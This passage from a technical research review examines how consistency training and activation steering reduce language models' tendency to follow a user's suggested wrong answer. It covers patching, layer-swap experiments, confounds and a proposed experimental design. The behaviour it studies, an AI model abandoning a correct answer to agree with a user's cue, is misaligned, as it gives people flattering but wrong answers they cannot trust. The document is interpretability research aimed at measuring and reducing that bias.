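Their patching experiment is more informative. They took cued questions where the original model followed the suggestion to a wrong answer and the trained model answered correctly, then copied the trained model's vector into the original model at a single layer. With the ACT model's vector at layer 26, the original model answered 78% of these questions correctly. Its later layers were unchanged and could still attend to the user's opinion, but they didn't restore enough of the bias to flip those answers.

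The other 22% are harder to interpret because the later layers may have restored the bias, or the vector may hold the correction in a form that only the trained layers can use. Patches at early layers barely helped. The original model may have read the opinion again after an early patch, or the early vectors may not yet have contained anything that affects the answer. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but lens readings after the patch could.

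Gautam and colleagues also argue that BCT works differently from the other three methods. At layer 13, the directions for ACT, MLPCT and AttCT have an average cosine similarity of about 0.75 to 0.79 with each other, and BCT's direction is nearly unrelated to them. But BCT did not change this model's bias on MMLU, so its direction is weak evidence of how BCT works when it does reduce bias.

### The route of the cue after training

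Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT on the same data. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,213 questions, each preceded by a suggested answer. With learning rates 10 to 100 times higher than those in the code of Gautam and colleagues, BCT reduced the bias in both models.

To test whether the cue still acts through the same circuit after training, the researchers patched three heads in Llama and seven in Gemma. All three Llama heads and four of the Gemma heads come from *Many Biases, One Circuit*. The researchers chose the other three Gemma heads using patching and attention measurements on the original model. For the answers that the cue still flipped after training, they replaced these heads' activations at the answer position with those from the plain prompt. If training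 had removed the circuit, the remaining flips would have to come through another route, and the patch would no longer reverse them.

They also swapped layers between models. They copied the trained attention weights into the original model, one block of layers at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's improvement each mixed model reproduced. The results for Llama, with layers numbered from 0, are:

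| | Follows the trained cue | Remaining flips that the patch reverses | Layers 0–8 | Layers 9–14 | Layers 15–18 | Layers 19–31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.5% | 65.0% | | | | |
| BCT | 35.0% | 59.8% | 71% | 72% | 28% | 25% |
| ACT | 23.6% | 67.8% | 73% | 70% | 11% | 8% |
| AttCT | 27.4% | 68.6% | 72% | 70% | 14% | 7% |
| RMCT | 4.2% | 80.8% | | | | |

The last four columns give the share of the improvement that each block reproduces. RMCT also changes weights outside the attention heads, so this swap can't test it. In Gemma, the patch reversed 82% of flips before training and 84% to 91% afterwards. Patching random heads from the same layers reversed at most 12% of flips in either model.

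None of the four methods removes the circuit. But the patching result covers only questions on which the trained model still follows a cue, and most of those cues are of kinds absent from its training. The same heads may carry much less of the cue on questions where training stopped the model from following it.

In the layer swap, most of the improvement from ACT and AttCT comes from layers before the circuit. When Llama has trained attention weights only in layers 0 to 8, layers 9 to 31 keep their original attention weights and can still read the cue. But the mixed model keeps about 70% of the improvement, so the original later layers don't generally undo an early correction. The blocks' shares of the improvement add up to more than 100% because either early block can produce most of it alone.

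Later heads still have access to the cue after training. In Gemma, Gupta and colleagues measured attention from the answer position to the cue in three heads in layers 13 and 14. Across the trained-cue questions they examined, this attention fell by only 11% to 14% after ACT and AttCT. It fell by about a fifth on questions where training had corrected the answer, and by 2% or less where the model still followed the cue.

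The comparison contains no lens readings, so any claim that the cue effect regrows in later layers would be an inference. On the remaining errors, the effect may be low up to layer 14 and rise when the circuit acts. Even that curve wouldn't show that training had reduced the cue effect before it regrew, because the lens also shows almost no cue effect before layer 17 in the original Llama.

### Changes that can pass for regrowth

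The position of the cue can produce a false case of regrowth. ACT removed 93% of Llama's tendency to follow wrong cues when the cue came before the question, as in training, but only 7% when it came at the end of the prompt. A researcher who moved the cue to the end would find a large late cue effect in a trained model, but the effect would come from bias that training had barely reduced.

The results also depend on which tokens are scored. Llama often begins its answer with a single token that combines an opening bracket and the letter. Gupta and colleagues at first scored only the bare letter and the letter with a leading space. This readout differed from the written answer on 6.9% of prompts for the original model, 11.6% after ACT and 19.7% after BCT. With it, BCT even appeared to make Llama follow new kinds of cue more often. In a lens reading with the same tokens, a change in answer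 format could look like a change in bias.

Merging the trained adapters into the model's weights also introduces error. The adapters are small matrices that training adds to the original weights, and rounding during the merge can erase part of a small update. Only 3 of 51 merged models stayed within the tolerance Gupta and colleagues had set. Merging made RMCT look weaker in both models. Researchers should therefore take lens readings from the same version of the model, merged or unmerged, that they used to test its behaviour.

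A bias can also return with further training. After 125 more steps on ordinary instructions, all the models trained against the cue followed it more often. The original models did too, and for the Gemma methods, the difference between the two increases was within the variation between training runs. This relapse comes from a change in the weights, so it isn't evidence that late layers amplify a bias that earlier layers had reduced.

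Training seems to reduce the weight of any suggestion in that position, so a smaller cue effect doesn't mean that the model has learned to keep to the correct answer. Gupta and colleagues took questions that Llama answered wrongly without a cue, both before and after ACT, and suggested either the correct option or another wrong one. After ACT, the rate at which Llama followed the suggestion fell from 66% to 18% for correct options and from 57% to 15% for wrong ones.

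### Steering at every layer

Steering doesn't change the weights, so it is easier to know at which layers it counteracts the bias. In the alignment-tuning paper, though, Gupta and colleagues subtracted their bias direction at the answer position after every layer in the same run. This repaired 7% to 20% of flips, compared with under 5% for a random direction. But if the cue effect began to recover at layer 20, the next subtraction would reduce it again, so the experiment can't show whether the bias tends to grow back.

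The flips that steering failed to repair aren't evidence of regrowth either. The steering strength for each model was the one that repaired the most flips while keeping at least 90% of the correct answers under a cue. In Llama, this rule allowed only weak steering, which repaired 7.4% of the flips. Another experiment on Llama used the same kind of direction at five times the strength, without that limit, and repaired 29.2%. Steering at the weaker setting may never have suppressed much of the bias that remained.

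Like the average difference that Joswin and colleagues tested, the direction mixes flips toward different letters, so subtracting it could leave intact most of the information about which option the user named.

The direction predicts flips best at 55% to 74% of the network's depth, or layers 18 to 24 in a 32-layer model. Prediction gets worse in later layers. The vectors there contain more information about the particular letter, and that alone may make a direction averaged over letters worse at separating flips from resisted pairs, so the drop doesn't show that the bias fades and then returns before the answer. Prediction accuracy also has no fixed relation to the size of the logit gap.

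Gupta and colleagues compared each assistant model with its base version as well. They counted the flips over 25 combinations of cue and dataset:

| Model | Flips, base version | Flips, assistant version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

A flip requires a correct answer on the plain prompt, so a base model that answers fewer questions correctly has fewer chances to flip. This makes rates a fairer comparison than counts. OLMo's base version flipped on 5.3% of the pairs it had answered correctly on the plain prompt, and the version after the first stage of assistant training flipped on 57.7%. The increase is large, but the counts exaggerate it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that Qwen may be an exception because its pretraining data included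 text from earlier Qwen assistants, though they couldn't test this.

Assistant training therefore strengthens the effect of these cues in most of the models, and consistency training weakens it again. Neither comparison shows how the effect changes across layers within a single run. A base model that flips few answers is also no substitute for a run in which an intervention has reduced the cue effect at a known layer.

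### Why a reduced bias might grow back

Rana's experiment with forbidden words comes closest to showing regrowth, because the last two layers restored most of the suppression after Rana erased it from the answer position. But that suppression came from an instruction to avoid a word, not from a hint toward a wrong answer. The regrowth is also inferred from the output, because Rana didn't trace the lens curve after the erasure.

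The simplest explanation for Rana's result is that later heads attend to the instruction again. The same could happen with a cue, because patching or steering the answer position leaves the user's opinion in the prompt, where any later head can attend to it. For opinions in Llama, however, Chen and colleagues' patches of the early opinion heads suggest that this later attention usually has a weak effect, as does the layer swap.

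When Gautam and colleagues applied AttCT only to the last quarter of Gemma-3-4B's layers, the bias fell below 0.001, compared with 0.005 when they applied it to all layers. This doesn't show that late heads were reading the cue directly. A late head's attention pattern depends on the vectors that earlier layers produce, so training can satisfy a late target by changing early layers.

Another possibility is self-repair, in which other components compensate for part of what an intervention removed. For example, a late head might normally lower the logit of any letter that already has a large lead. If a patch reduces B's lead, the head lowers B's logit less, and B regains some of its lead. Self-repair is more plausible after a patch or a steering vector than after training, because compensation that restored the cued answer would raise the training loss, and further training would tend to remove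 it.

Rescaling by the normalisation can also enlarge any cue effect that remains after an intervention. It can restore an effect that has fallen to exactly zero only if it scales the plain and cued runs by different amounts. Suppose both gaps are −2, so the cue effect is zero, and later layers enlarge the plain gap to −4 but the cued gap only to −3. The cue effect is then 1, although no layer has written anything new in favour of B.

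An incomplete intervention could also look like regrowth. A steering vector may remove the part of the bias that the lens can detect but leave the user's opinion at the answer position, stored as a reference to the option the user named. Later heads would then look up that option and raise its score. The lens would show the bias falling and then recovering, although the reference was present throughout.

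These four explanations can produce the same curve after an intervention, but they differ in what the later layers do without one. In an invented example, an intervention at layer 18 lowers the cue effect from 3 to 0.5, and the effect then recovers to 2.5.

| Explanation | Cue effect without the intervention, layers 18 to 32 | With it, layers 18 to 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Later heads read the cue again | 3 → 5 | 0.5 → 2.5 |
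| Later heads use a signal that the intervention missed | 3 → 5 | 0.5 → 2.5 |
| Self-repair | 3 → 3 | 0.5 → 2.5 |
| Rescaling | 3 → 15 | 0.5 → 2.5 |

In the first two rows, the later layers add 2 in both cases. With self-repair, they add something only in response to the intervention. Rescaling multiplies both values by five.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The researcher would start with questions that the model answers correctly on the plain prompt, regardless of its answer after the intervention. Each question needs a plain run, a cued run and a cued run with the intervention, with a lens reading and the size of the vector recorded after every layer. A fixed steering vector should be applied only to the cued run. If the researcher subtracted it from both runs, it would largely cancel in the cue effect at that layer, so the effect would not drop there and there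 would be no recovery to measure in later layers.

Four further steps would then distinguish the causes of a recovery:

- Divide the vectors from all layers and runs by one fixed scale before computing the gaps. A recovery that comes from rescaling disappears.
- Repeat the run with the intervention, but hold the outputs of all later heads and MLPs at their values from the ordinary cued run. Self-repair disappears, because the components can no longer respond to the intervention. In the example, the effect stays at 0.5, whereas it still reaches 2.5 in the first two rows.
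- Block attention from the answer position to the cue after layer 18. The recovery disappears if later heads were reading the cue again, and remains if they were using a signal already at the answer position.
- Replace the entire vector at the answer position with the plain one at layer 18. This removes any hidden signal there too, so whatever cue effect appears later must depend on information from other tokens.

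If the cue comes before the options, it may also have changed the vectors at the option tokens. Only blocking attention to the cue wouldn't stop that influence, so the researcher would also have to put plain vectors at those tokens.

A trained model needs a different baseline because training does not lower the effect at just one layer. The researcher would compare the trained and original models at the same depth, each with its own plain and cued runs. If the trained model's cue effect were 20% of the original's at layer 20 and 80% at the output, the late layers would have restored much of what training had removed, provided the lens is equally accurate for both models. The mixed models from the layer swap could test this. In a model with trained attention weights up to layer 14 and original weights after that, lens readings at every layer would show whether the original late layers restore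 the bias.
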